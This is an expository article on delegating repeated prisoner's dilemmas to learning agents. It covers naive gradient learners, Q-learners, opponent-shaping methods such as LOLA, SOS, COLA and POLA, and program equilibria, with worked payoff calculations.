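# Repeated games played by delegated learning agents: opponent-aware learning in the prisoner's dilemma

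## Delegating a prisoner's dilemma to learning agents

When two parties delegate a game, each has a learning algorithm choose its moves. The algorithms play each other many times, adjusting as they go, and each party receives what its algorithm earns. Online advertising already works roughly like this. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes advertisers who enter a few key figures into a website, whose software then bids for them in a long series of auctions. Sellers who let an algorithm set their prices are in much the same position.

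Research on the subject draws on game theory, the economics of delegation and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn from rewards in a shared environment. The principal is the person or firm that chooses an algorithm and receives the payoff, and the algorithm is the principal's learning agent. The agents play the underlying game. Each principal's choice of agent is a move in a second game, the delegation game, which many papers call the meta-game. The underlying game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, because it is the simplest case in which two players who each do the sensible thing both end up worse off.

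### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are for the row player. Hutter (2021) used them in experiments with learning agents in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 30 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 40 | P = 10 |

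The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 40 instead of 30 against a cooperator and 10 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is a dominant strategy, the better move whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would earn 30 instead of 10 if they both cooperated, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

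With these numbers, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 10 and raises the other player's by 30, whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation also yields more than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average only 20 a round.

Repetition can change the outcome, but a good deal hangs on how the game ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. John Nash, in comments on a draft of their report, already separated games of fixed length from games that may always go on. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument, backward induction, makes constant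 defection the only outcome for players who are rational and know each other to be so. (People often cooperate in long games of fixed length anyway, until the last few rounds, which suggests that the assumptions are too strong.)

Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability gamma that another follows. Gamma can also be treated as a discount factor in a game that never ends, where each round's payoff counts for gamma times as much as the one before, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Suppose also that one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Each time the other player cooperates, they lose 10 in that round and gain 30 in the next. Cooperating is worthwhile when 30 × gamma exceeds 10, that is, when gamma is above one third. Above that threshold, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium and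 cooperate in every round.

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, shows that for any fraction between zero and one there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which became famous in the early 1980s, were one attempt to find out whether players would cooperate. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, then won the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod's entrants were principals of a kind, since each submitted a program and received the score it earned. Unlike a learning agent, however, tit-for-tat never revises its own rule.

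### Policies and gradient steps

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. In a single round, it is just the probability of cooperating. In a repeated game, the simplest policies that can reciprocate are memory-one policies, which react only to the last round. A memory-one policy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the opening round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. If each outcome is written with the player's own move first, tit-for-tat always cooperates in the opening round and after CC or DC, and never cooperates after CD or DD. For an unconditional defector, all five probabilities are zero.

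In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) cite a theorem of William Press and Freeman Dyson to justify restricting each policy to five numbers. By this theorem, a player with a good memory-one policy can in effect force the whole game to be played as a memory-one game.

Most of the agents in this literature learn by gradient steps. Take the single-round game, and let x be one agent's probability of cooperating and y the other's. The first agent's expected payoff is

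u(x, y) = 10 − 10x + 30y

The gradient is the slope of this payoff as x changes. Here it is −10 for every value of y. A gradient step moves x a little way in the direction that raises the payoff:

new x = old x + alpha × slope

The learning rate, alpha, scales the agent's own step. Suppose both agents start at 0.5, where each expects 20, and both use an alpha of 0.01. The first step takes each agent from 0.5 to 0.4. If only one had moved, its payoff would have risen to 21, but because both moved, both now expect 18. They continue until neither cooperates at all, because each step would raise the agent's payoff if the other agent stood still.

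(Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. Some studies simply stop the motion at the boundary. Others, Hutter's among them, let the agent adjust an unbounded number, a parameter, and convert it to a probability with an S-shaped function.)

In a repeated game, the agent follows the gradient of its total discounted payoff, which now depends on the other agent's policy. Against an agent that ignores the last round, cooperating still loses 10 and gains nothing. Against tit-for-tat, with the discount factor gamma at 0.96 as in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, giving up the same 10 brings back 28.8 in discounted payoff. An agent therefore benefits from learning to cooperate with reciprocal policies, if it ever encounters them.

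### What the principals choose

A learning agent consists of a starting policy and a learning rule, the procedure, with its settings, by which the agent updates its policy. Write p₁(0) and p₂(0) for the two starting policies and L₁ and L₂ for the two rules. Once the principals have chosen, the rest is mechanical:

p₁(k+1) = L₁(p₁(k), p₂(k))

p₂(k+1) = L₂(p₁(k), p₂(k))

K updates produce a path of policy pairs. A rule that uses only observed moves and payoffs fits the same scheme, with the record of play replacing the other agent's policy. A scoring rule turns the path into a payoff for each principal, W₁ and W₂. Under final-game scoring, each principal receives only the payoff of one game played after training. Under summed scoring, it receives the total, average or discounted total of the payoffs earned along the path. The choice of scoring rule can change which agent is best to submit.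 If any part of the process is random, W₁ and W₂ are expected values. A pair of agents is a Nash equilibrium of the delegation game when neither principal could raise its own W by submitting a different agent while the other principal's agent stays the same.

Studies differ greatly in how much the principals may choose, and their results differ accordingly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest version, in which two firms face a prisoner's dilemma between a high and a low price. Both firms' algorithms follow the gradient, the starting probabilities are given, and each firm sets only its alpha. Every positive alpha eventually leads to the low price, so the firms compete only over the path to it, and W is the discounted profit along that path.

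*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the designers more to set. Its agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. A designer sets the learning rate, the rate of random exploration and the discount factor. Ten values for each setting give a thousand possible agents on each side and a million pairings, and the researchers simulated every pairing forty times. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) lets the principal choose both parts of the agent, a type of pretrained starting policy and a rule for adapting it during play.

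In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, the learning algorithm is fixed, and the user chooses only what to tell it about their own payoffs, much as owners in an older economic literature chose what to reward their managers for. The user is scored on the average of their true payoffs, so a false report can benefit them.

A principal may also choose among finished agents. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, treat a deployer's choice among ten language models as a move in the upper game and argue that "choosing a model is choosing a strategy". Their results show that this choice alone can settle much of how a game is played. In their game of chicken, where the worst outcome comes when both players dare, one 8-billion-parameter model dared in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger model of the same family never did. The study fits the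 definition less closely because the fielded models saw only the current round, so any learning took place in the program that selected them, and because none of its five games was a prisoner's dilemma.

### Rounds, updates and the final game

Words like "repeated" and "step" can refer to three different time scales here, and papers with similar headlines can differ in which ones they include. The first is the rounds within one repeated game, during which policies may react to earlier moves but do not change. The second is the updates during training, which change the policies. The third, if present, is a final game that the agents play with frozen policies after training, and it determines the principals' payoffs.

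| Time scale | Hutter | Foerster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds inside a repeated game | None in the main experiments | Yes, without end, with gamma = 0.96 |
| Updates during training | One after each single-round game, 1,000 in all | One after each whole repeated game |
| Final game with frozen policies | Yes, a single round that pays the principals | No separate one, though the results describe the policies at the end of training |

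Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, the best-known form of opponent-aware learning, in which an agent takes into account how the other agent will update its policy. Their agents keep their policies fixed during each repeated game and learn between games. When the trained agents cooperate, they can do so for the familiar reason that defecting in one round invites the other agent to defect in the next.

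Hutter removed those rounds, so the agents play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, update, and play another. In place of the inner rounds, Hutter's experiments use transparency. Each agent can predict how the other will act against it, so a policy can include a response such as "cooperate if the other is going to cooperate". For comparison, Hutter also restored the inner rounds by running an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 0.99. Mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome there too, for agents that assumed middling step sizes for each other's updates. Transparency and repetition seem to have similar effects, at least in this game.

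The scales can also merge, as they do for Carissimo and colleagues' Q-learners, which update after every round. The designers receive the average profit over all 40,000 rounds, with no frozen game at the end. Luo and colleagues let agents train beforehand at no cost, then match them for a shorter stretch in which every round counts and the agents keep learning. Their reason is that few firms could wait the roughly 1.5 million rounds that two Q-learners needed to arrive at high prices in one well-known pricing experiment.

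Discounting also means different things in these papers. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the discount factor weights the rounds within a game between fixed policies. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model, discounting applies over the course of training, so a firm that discounts heavily cares about the first few updates and hardly at all about where the agents settle. Carissimo and colleagues give each agent a discount factor, which is one of the settings the designer chooses, but they do not discount the designer's own score.

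### Do principals have it easier than players?

Hutter asks whether a good outcome for both sides is easier to reach in the game between principals than in the game between their agents. One reason to doubt this is that a principal can always submit an agent that defects and never learns. Under final-game scoring with the running payoffs, that agent earns 10 + 30y, where y is the other agent's probability of cooperating at the end of training, while mutual cooperation earns each side 30. For cooperation to survive this deviation, the other agent must finish training with y no higher than two thirds against a constant defector, but near 1 against a cooperator.

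Simple gradient learning in the single-round game fails the second half of that test. Its slope is −10 against both cooperators and defectors, so it punishes both. A rule that moved y towards the other agent's x would pass both halves, as a sort of tit-for-tat over updates instead of rounds. But backward induction would then apply to the updates. If the principals know when training stops, one of them can submit an agent that cooperates until the last update, then switches to defection and earns 40. With no restriction on the agents, and a final policy that is just a probability, mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium of the delegation game.

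So delegation alone does not solve the dilemma. It helps only if at least one other condition holds: the policies can still react in the final game, through inner rounds or transparency; the score counts play during training; or the principals are limited in which agents they may send. Most of the positive results rely on at least one of these conditions, and it matters which one, because a real market may meet one and not the others.

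A toy example from Luo and colleagues has inner rounds and a short list of agents. Each agent starts with either tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, and has a slow or a fast learning rule. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. The simulated delegation game has an equilibrium in which one principal sends win-stay, lose-shift and lets it learn, the other sends tit-for-tat and leaves it as it is, and the agents cooperate. Neither principal could send an unconditional defector, though, and Luo and colleagues note that a different draw from the same pool of pretrained policies could have replaced win-stay, lose-shift with an unconditional cooperator.

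## What naive learners do, and how an opponent-aware learner differs

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the other agent's policy were fixed. With the running payoffs, that gradient is always −10 in the single-round game, so two naive learners end in mutual defection. Other payoffs lead to the same place. With x and y again as the two probabilities of cooperating, the expected payoff in any single-round prisoner's dilemma is

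u(x, y) = xyR + x(1 − y)S + (1 − x)yT + (1 − x)(1 − y)P

and its slope in x is

y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P)

R is below T and S is below P in every prisoner's dilemma, so the slope is negative for every y. An agent that adjusts an unbounded parameter, which the S-shaped (sigmoid) function converts to x, follows this slope multiplied by x(1 − x). That factor shrinks near constant defection, which slows the agent down, but it stays positive, so the agent never moves back toward cooperation.

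### Naive learners with memory

Memory-one policies could in principle let naive learners reach cooperation, since a partner who reciprocates makes cooperation worthwhile. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the infinitely repeated game, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. Over 50 training runs from random starting policies, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 earned by constant mutual defection. The researchers also reported a 20.8% probability that these agents played tit-for-tat, but this can hardly mean that a fifth of the runs ended in cooperation, because the average would then have been about −1.8.

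A simpler class of policies shows why naive learners struggle to find reciprocity. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) describe each agent by two numbers: p, the probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other has defected. The difference, r = p − q, measures how reciprocal the agent is. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, and an unconditional defector or cooperator has an r of 0.

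Suppose cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. In the running example, c is 10 and b is 30. Let x₁ and x₂ now stand for how often each agent cooperates in the long run. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with r₂ more after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Agent 1's average payoff, counted from the mutual-defection payoff, is bx₂ − cx₁. Substituting for x₂ gives

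bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Agent 1 therefore gains from cooperating more only if r₂ exceeds c/b, which is one third with the running payoffs. Gamma had to exceed the same threshold for cooperation with tit-for-tat to be worthwhile, because discounting and partial reciprocity both reduce the return on cooperating. If p and q start at random values between 0 and 1, the chance that r exceeds one third is only two in nine. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, c/b is one half and the chance falls to one in eight. Most naive learners thus start with a partner who doesn't reward cooperation enough, and both cooperate less.

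The formula also shows that, against a fixed partner of this kind, agent 1's payoff depends on how often it cooperates, not when. A naive learner therefore has no reason to become reciprocal itself. Reciprocity raises an agent's payoff by influencing what the other agent learns, but a naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed.

### When learning rates differ

Naive learners can still end up cooperating in a large group if some learn more slowly than others. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random starting values of p and q and a c/b of one half. Each agent plays all the others, and then they all take a gradient step at once. The population ends in unconditional defection when every agent has an alpha of 0.2, but near generous tit-for-tat when the alphas range from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation,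 and here it forgives about half of all defections.

Slow learners can make cooperation recover. At the start, too few agents are reciprocal for anyone to gain by cooperating, so everyone's p and q begin to fall. But p matters only after a partner has cooperated, so the slope of the payoff in p shrinks as cooperation becomes rare. By then the fast learners have lost most of their p and q, but some slow learners that started with a high p still have it. Their q keeps falling to its minimum, so they punish defection and still reward cooperation. If enough of these agents are left, the others start to gain by cooperating. The population then moves towards generous tit-for-tat, where r equals c/b and no agent can gain by changing how much it cooperates.

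Wolfe and Plotkin checked this account by swapping the learning rates once q had reached its lowest point everywhere. The population with varied rates still reached cooperation after all its agents were given the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection after being given varied rates. How much reciprocity had survived up to that point largely determined the outcome. In 500 more simulations of each kind of population, they moved random groups of agents away from generous tit-for-tat. The populations with varied rates always recovered their reciprocity, and the uniform ones never did.

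Two principals probably could not make use of this. The mechanism needs a population large enough for a reciprocal minority to survive, and even with ten agents, only a small to moderate share of the simulated populations reached cooperation over much of the range of payoffs and learning rates. Random noise in the updates can replace varied learning rates in a large population, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still converged to mutual defection. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' single-round pricing game, two firms with unequal learning rates still reached the low price, only by a different path.

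### Q-learners in the same game

Q-learning agents choose moves from a table of estimated values instead of following a payoff gradient. They usually play the move with the higher estimate and sometimes experiment. Like naive gradient learners, they don't account for the other agent's learning, but they do cooperate some of the time.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Q-learners in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with three values of R and four discount factors. They ran 1,000 pairs in each version, waited for the policies to stop changing, and then measured 1,000 rounds of play. Cooperation generally rose with R and with the discount factor but never exceeded 60% with the standard settings. People playing the same games in the laboratory cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was significant in eight.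 The gap was widest with a discount factor of 0.75 and an R of 40 (T, P and S were 50, 25 and 12), where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%.

More experimentation during training made the algorithms cooperate more than people when the discount factor was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, but it lowered cooperation further in most of the harder games.

Q-learning also does not produce a single policy in this game, and the policies it does produce are rather odd. Some pairs learned tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Others learned to cooperate only after both had defected, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. People hardly ever play win-stay, lose-shift, but they often use grim trigger. In its memory-one form, grim trigger starts by cooperating and then defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. The algorithms almost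 never learned it with a fixed partner, but when Kasberger and colleagues rematched them within larger groups, it became common and the alternating policy disappeared.

Those agents eventually stop experimenting, but an algorithm in a changing market probably shouldn't. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept both the exploration rate and alpha constant. Such agents never settle, so the useful measure is how much of their time they spend in cooperative policies. This can be the larger share, depending mostly on how easily a run of bad luck can reverse the agents' ranking of their moves. Cooperation lasts longer if the moves' estimated values lie further apart when both agents play win-stay, lose-shift than when both always defect. A boundary built on this comparison predicted the simulated outcomes well, with F1 accuracy scores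 between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The outcome also depends on where the agents start. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a related family of value-learning agents and proves that, for a middle range of discount factors, agents that start at random end up at grim trigger with probability between 1/16 and 3/4. These bounds are wide, and they fit the general picture that cooperation between Q-learners is possible but depends on settings and luck that a principal may not control.

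### Adding the other agent's next step

A naive learner computes the gradient for its update using the other agent's current policy, whereas an opponent-aware learner uses the policy that the other agent will have after its next update.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the agents' parameters, one number each for simplicity, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. Write ∂₁ for the slope as θ₁ changes and ∂₂ for the slope as θ₂ changes. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will take one naive step of size eta:

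step₂ = eta × ∂₂V₂

Instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), agent 1 now maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + step₂). If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁ + step₂ × ∂₂V₁

The step itself depends on θ₁, because agent 2's gradient depends on what agent 1 is doing. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ by the product rule therefore gives three terms:

∂₁V₁ + eta × ∂₂V₂ × ∂₁∂₂V₁ + eta × ∂₂V₁ × ∂₁∂₂V₂

Agent 1 moves by alpha times this sum. (With more parameters the products become products of vectors and matrices, but nothing else changes.)

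The first term is the naive gradient. Hutter labels the second "anticipate" and the third "shape". The anticipate term corrects agent 1's gradient for agent 2's next update. The shape term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when θ₂ rises by how much raising θ₁ increases agent 2's gradient. If both are positive, agent 1 raises θ₁ even if this somewhat lowers its immediate payoff, because it makes agent 2 learn in a direction that benefits agent 1.

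In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, two opponent-aware learners defect just as naive ones do, unless their policies can react to each other. With the running payoffs, agent 2's gradient is constant, so agent 1 cannot influence it, and both extra terms are zero.

With inner rounds, agent 1 can influence the direction in which agent 2 learns. By the same algebra as before with the agents exchanged, agent 2 gains by cooperating more if br₁ − c is positive, and agent 1 controls r₁. By becoming more reciprocal, agent 1 can turn agent 2's gradient from defection towards cooperation, and each extra cooperation by agent 2 is worth b to agent 1. The shape term includes this benefit, so it gives agent 1 a reason to reciprocate that a naive learner lacks.

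Researchers have combined the terms in several ways. Zhang and Lesser studied the first method, Look Ahead, in 2010 and proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if the steps are small enough. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. LOLA added the shape term. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) then introduced SOS, which uses as much of the shape term as its designers considered safe.

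| Learning rule | Naive gradient | Anticipate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Yes | No | No |
| Look Ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| LOLA in Foerster and colleagues' original | Yes | No | Yes |
| LOLA in Letcher and colleagues' and Hutter's versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SOS | Yes | Yes | Multiplied by p, between 0 and 1 |

The p in SOS is unrelated to the p of a reactive policy. The agent recalculates it before every step so that the combined step does not point against the Look Ahead step and the shape term fades out as the naive gradients approach zero. Letcher and colleagues computed one p for all the agents. Hutter lets each agent compute its own, since two principals who have not coordinated could hardly share one.

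Hutter also differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + step₂) exactly, without the small-step approximation, and does not require eta to match the other agent's real learning rate, alpha. The principal chooses eta, and a value far above alpha amounts to looking several steps ahead.

### One update by hand

The ultimatum game illustrates the shape term with little arithmetic. In Hutter's version, a proposer offers either a fair split of $10, with $5 each, or an unfair one, with $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair split. If the responder refuses an unfair one, both get nothing.

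Let f be the probability that the proposer offers the fair split and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one. The expected payoffs are

proposer: 5f + 8(1 − f)a

responder: 5f + 2(1 − f)a

Each agent adjusts a parameter that the sigmoid function turns into its probability. If both probabilities start at one half, a small change in an agent's parameter initially moves that agent's probability by a quarter as much, because the sigmoid's slope there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

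The responder's naive gradient is 2 × (1 − f) × 0.25 = 0.25. It would be positive at any other starting point too, because two dollars are always better than none. A naive responder therefore learns to accept unfair offers, and the proposer then learns to make them.

The anticipate term is eta multiplied by two factors. The first is the proposer's own gradient, (5 − 8a) × 0.25 = 0.25, which is positive because the proposer is currently moving towards fairness. The second is the change in the responder's gradient for each unit that the proposer's parameter rises, −2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.125, which is negative because accepting unfair offers matters less when there are fewer of them. The term is therefore −0.031 eta.

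For the shape term, the responder gains (5 − 2a) × 0.25 = 1 per unit increase in the proposer's parameter. The proposer's gradient towards fairness falls by 8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5 per unit increase in the responder's parameter, because a more compliant responder makes unfair offers more profitable. Multiplying these two rates by eta gives −0.5 eta.

Altogether, the responder's gradient is

0.25 − 0.031 eta − 0.5 eta ≈ 0.25 − 0.53 eta

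Above an eta of about 0.47, the responder learns to refuse unfair offers instead of accepting them. The exact version of LOLA also gives a threshold of 0.47. With alpha and eta both at 1, the responder's probability of accepting an unfair offer falls from 50% to 43% in one step, whereas a naive responder's would rise to 56%. Refusing costs the responder money in the current round and is worthwhile only because the responder expects it to change what the proposer learns.

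Shaping doesn't inherently promote fairness. If the proposer also uses LOLA, the same calculation gives it a gradient of 0.25 − 0.25 eta. Above an eta of 1, the proposer starts to favour unfair offers, to teach the responder that accepting is the only way to get paid.

An SOS responder, by contrast, can never learn to refuse, although refusing is its only means of bargaining. The first constraint on p, which makes SOS more stable, requires a responder with a single parameter to take a step with the same sign as the Look Ahead step, and that step is always positive in this game.

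### Two LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA against itself in the setting where naive learners earned −1.98. They ran the test once with exact gradients, which the agents can compute when they know both policies and the payoffs, and once with gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 simulated games.

| Pair of agents | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
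|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Full cooperation would earn −1, so the LOLA agents with exact gradients came close to it. Nobody had programmed them to play tit-for-tat, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when they did. Estimated gradients made the result less reliable, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.34 instead of 0.19. (Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament and matched LOLA against agents that reason one level further, which matters for the choice between learning rules.)

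Letcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with more learning rules and 300 runs each. LOLA and SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, with almost identical payoffs. Look Ahead and naive learners mostly defected, as did two other methods designed for stable convergence. Since Foerster and colleagues' original LOLA cooperates without the anticipate term, and Look Ahead has that term but fails to cooperate, it seems clear that the shape term produces the cooperation.

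But the term has to be strong enough. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) set alpha and eta to the same value and varied them together. With both at 0.03, every method they tried in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection.

### LOLA's faults and the attempts to repair them

LOLA can make both agents worse off in games where naive learners would do fine. Letcher and colleagues built the tandem game to show this. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions, and each would rather pedal forwards. If they apply forces x and y, the payoffs are

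V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²

V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each naive gradient is 2 − 2(x + y), so naive learners stop at x + y = 1, where their average payoff is zero. For two LOLA agents at the same point, the naive and anticipate terms vanish, but the shape term is eta × (−2) × (−2) = 4 eta. Each agent therefore raises its own variable on the assumption that the other will lower its variable in response, but neither does. With an eta of 0.1, they stop at x + y = 4/3 and lose 4/9 each on average. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

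SOS fixes the fault by shrinking the shape term near such resting points. Letcher and colleagues proved that, in every game with smooth payoffs, SOS with a small enough alpha converges to any stable resting point of the naive gradients that it starts near. LOLA has no such guarantee. In Letcher and colleagues' simulations of the tandem game, SOS agents averaged a payoff of zero.

One suspected cause of arrogance was that each LOLA agent assumes the other is naive, which is wrong whenever both use LOLA. Each agent could instead assume that the other uses LOLA, or that the other uses LOLA against a LOLA agent, and so on. But Willi and colleagues showed that the predicted updates may not converge as these levels are added. In the tandem game with step sizes of 1, the predicted update roughly doubles with each level.

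Their own method, COLA, avoids the ladder. It trains two neural networks to output the agents' updates, f₁ and f₂, and adjusts them until each update is the correct gradient step given the other:

f₁ = alpha × ∂₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = alpha × ∂₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

When both equations hold for all parameter values, each agent correctly predicts the other's next step. This helped in several games. Of the methods tested, including LOLA and SOS, only COLA consistently reached the fair split in the ultimatum game at high step sizes. At low step sizes, every method ended with the unfair split. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with step sizes of 1, COLA found a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff, although the networks satisfied the equations only roughly in that game.

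But the suspicion was wrong. Willi and colleagues proved that agents with perfectly consistent updates can still move away from the fixed points of the tandem game. An agent that knows exactly how the other will respond still has an incentive to influence the other's learning, and two agents who both try to do so may end up worse off than two who don't.

Another weakness of LOLA is that its behaviour depends on how the programmer writes down the policy. In the ultimatum game, if the agents adjust their probabilities directly, without the sigmoid function, the responder's gradient at one half becomes 1 − 34 eta, and the threshold for eta drops from 0.47 to about 0.03. With an eta of 0.1, the responder would learn to accept unfair offers with the sigmoid and to refuse them without it, though the game and the starting probabilities are identical. POLA, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in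 2022, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour instead of its parameters. According to *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024), the idealised form of POLA does not depend on the parameters at all.

POLA also learned to cooperate reliably in the Coin Game, a harder test than the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and get a point for each coin they pick up. If a coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses two points, so cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone.

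Like LOLA, POLA looks only a few updates ahead. Aghajohari and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the most profitable way to play against trained POLA agents. The algorithm exploited them, earning more than it would have by cooperating fully. An agent that expects its opponent to make a small adjustment has little protection against one that optimises fully. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore trained their agent against a neural network that approximates the best possible response to whatever the agent does. The search algorithm's best reply to the resulting agent was full cooperation. Other methods optimise over the opponent's whole training run.

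The most serious problem for two principals with competing interests is probably access to the other's agent. LOLA computes the other agent's next learning step from that agent's parameters and payoffs, and few firms would give either to a rival. Foerster and colleagues tried to do without the parameters by having each agent estimate the other's policy from its moves. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with access to the parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Most of this cooperation was lost when the agents had to estimate policies, with the figure falling to about 60%, compared with 50% for an agent that ignores colour.

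Later methods need less. *LOQA* (2024) introduced an agent that works from estimates of how much the other values each action. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, takes a similar approach and reduces it to one formula, given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. For two agents, the learner replaces its own advantage with

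own advantage + beta × gamma × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other's advantage)

where beta sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone better than expected for the learner, the bracketed sum is positive and the learner reinforces actions that help the other agent. If it has gone worse, the learner reinforces actions that hurt the other. This is close to tit-for-tat, and it needs no second derivatives. But the learner still has to estimate what is good for the other agent, which is difficult if it cannot observe the other's rewards.

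In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) count LOLA, SOS, COLA, POLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment among the methods that need some information about the opponent at every update. Once trained, their own learning rule, DUOS, uses only the moves and the agent's own rewards and payoff table. They trained it over many simulated lifetimes against copies of itself, naive learners and opponents built to exploit it. DUOS still needs information about opponents, but only during this training, when the designer controls both sides.

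## Cooperation in a final game that is played only once

If the final game is a single round and each policy is just a probability of cooperating, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff regardless of how the agents were trained. Training only determines each agent's probability of cooperating.

Cooperation can survive in a single round only if the agents' policies respond to each other. The round has no earlier moves, so an agent can respond only to a prediction of the other's move. To make that prediction, it needs some access to how the other agent decides.

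### From superrational players to Oesterheld's program

The idea of superrational cooperation goes back to Hofstadter's June 1983 magazine column, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. Superrational players assume that others who reason as they do will reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both. The argument is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

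Principals who submit computer programs can get the same result without settling that dispute. In the model of Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, each program can read the other's source code before it acts, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of submitting programs. One program that works is very short. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, each earns 30. A principal who submits anything else meets a defector and earns at most 10. (R. Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984.)

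Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria. They can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies can reach and that leave nobody worse off than under the harshest punishment. In the running example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, giving payoffs of 18 and 34. So transparency, like repetition, allows many outcomes besides full cooperation.

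Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space in either program leads to mutual defection. A program could instead run the other program and copy its move, but two such programs would call each other forever.

A program can search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defect if the search fails. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates once it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof of P would make P true. By the theorem, a proof of P must then exist. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works when the programs check only proofs up to a sufficiently large length. But it may be impossible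 to prove anything useful about a large neural network, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024).

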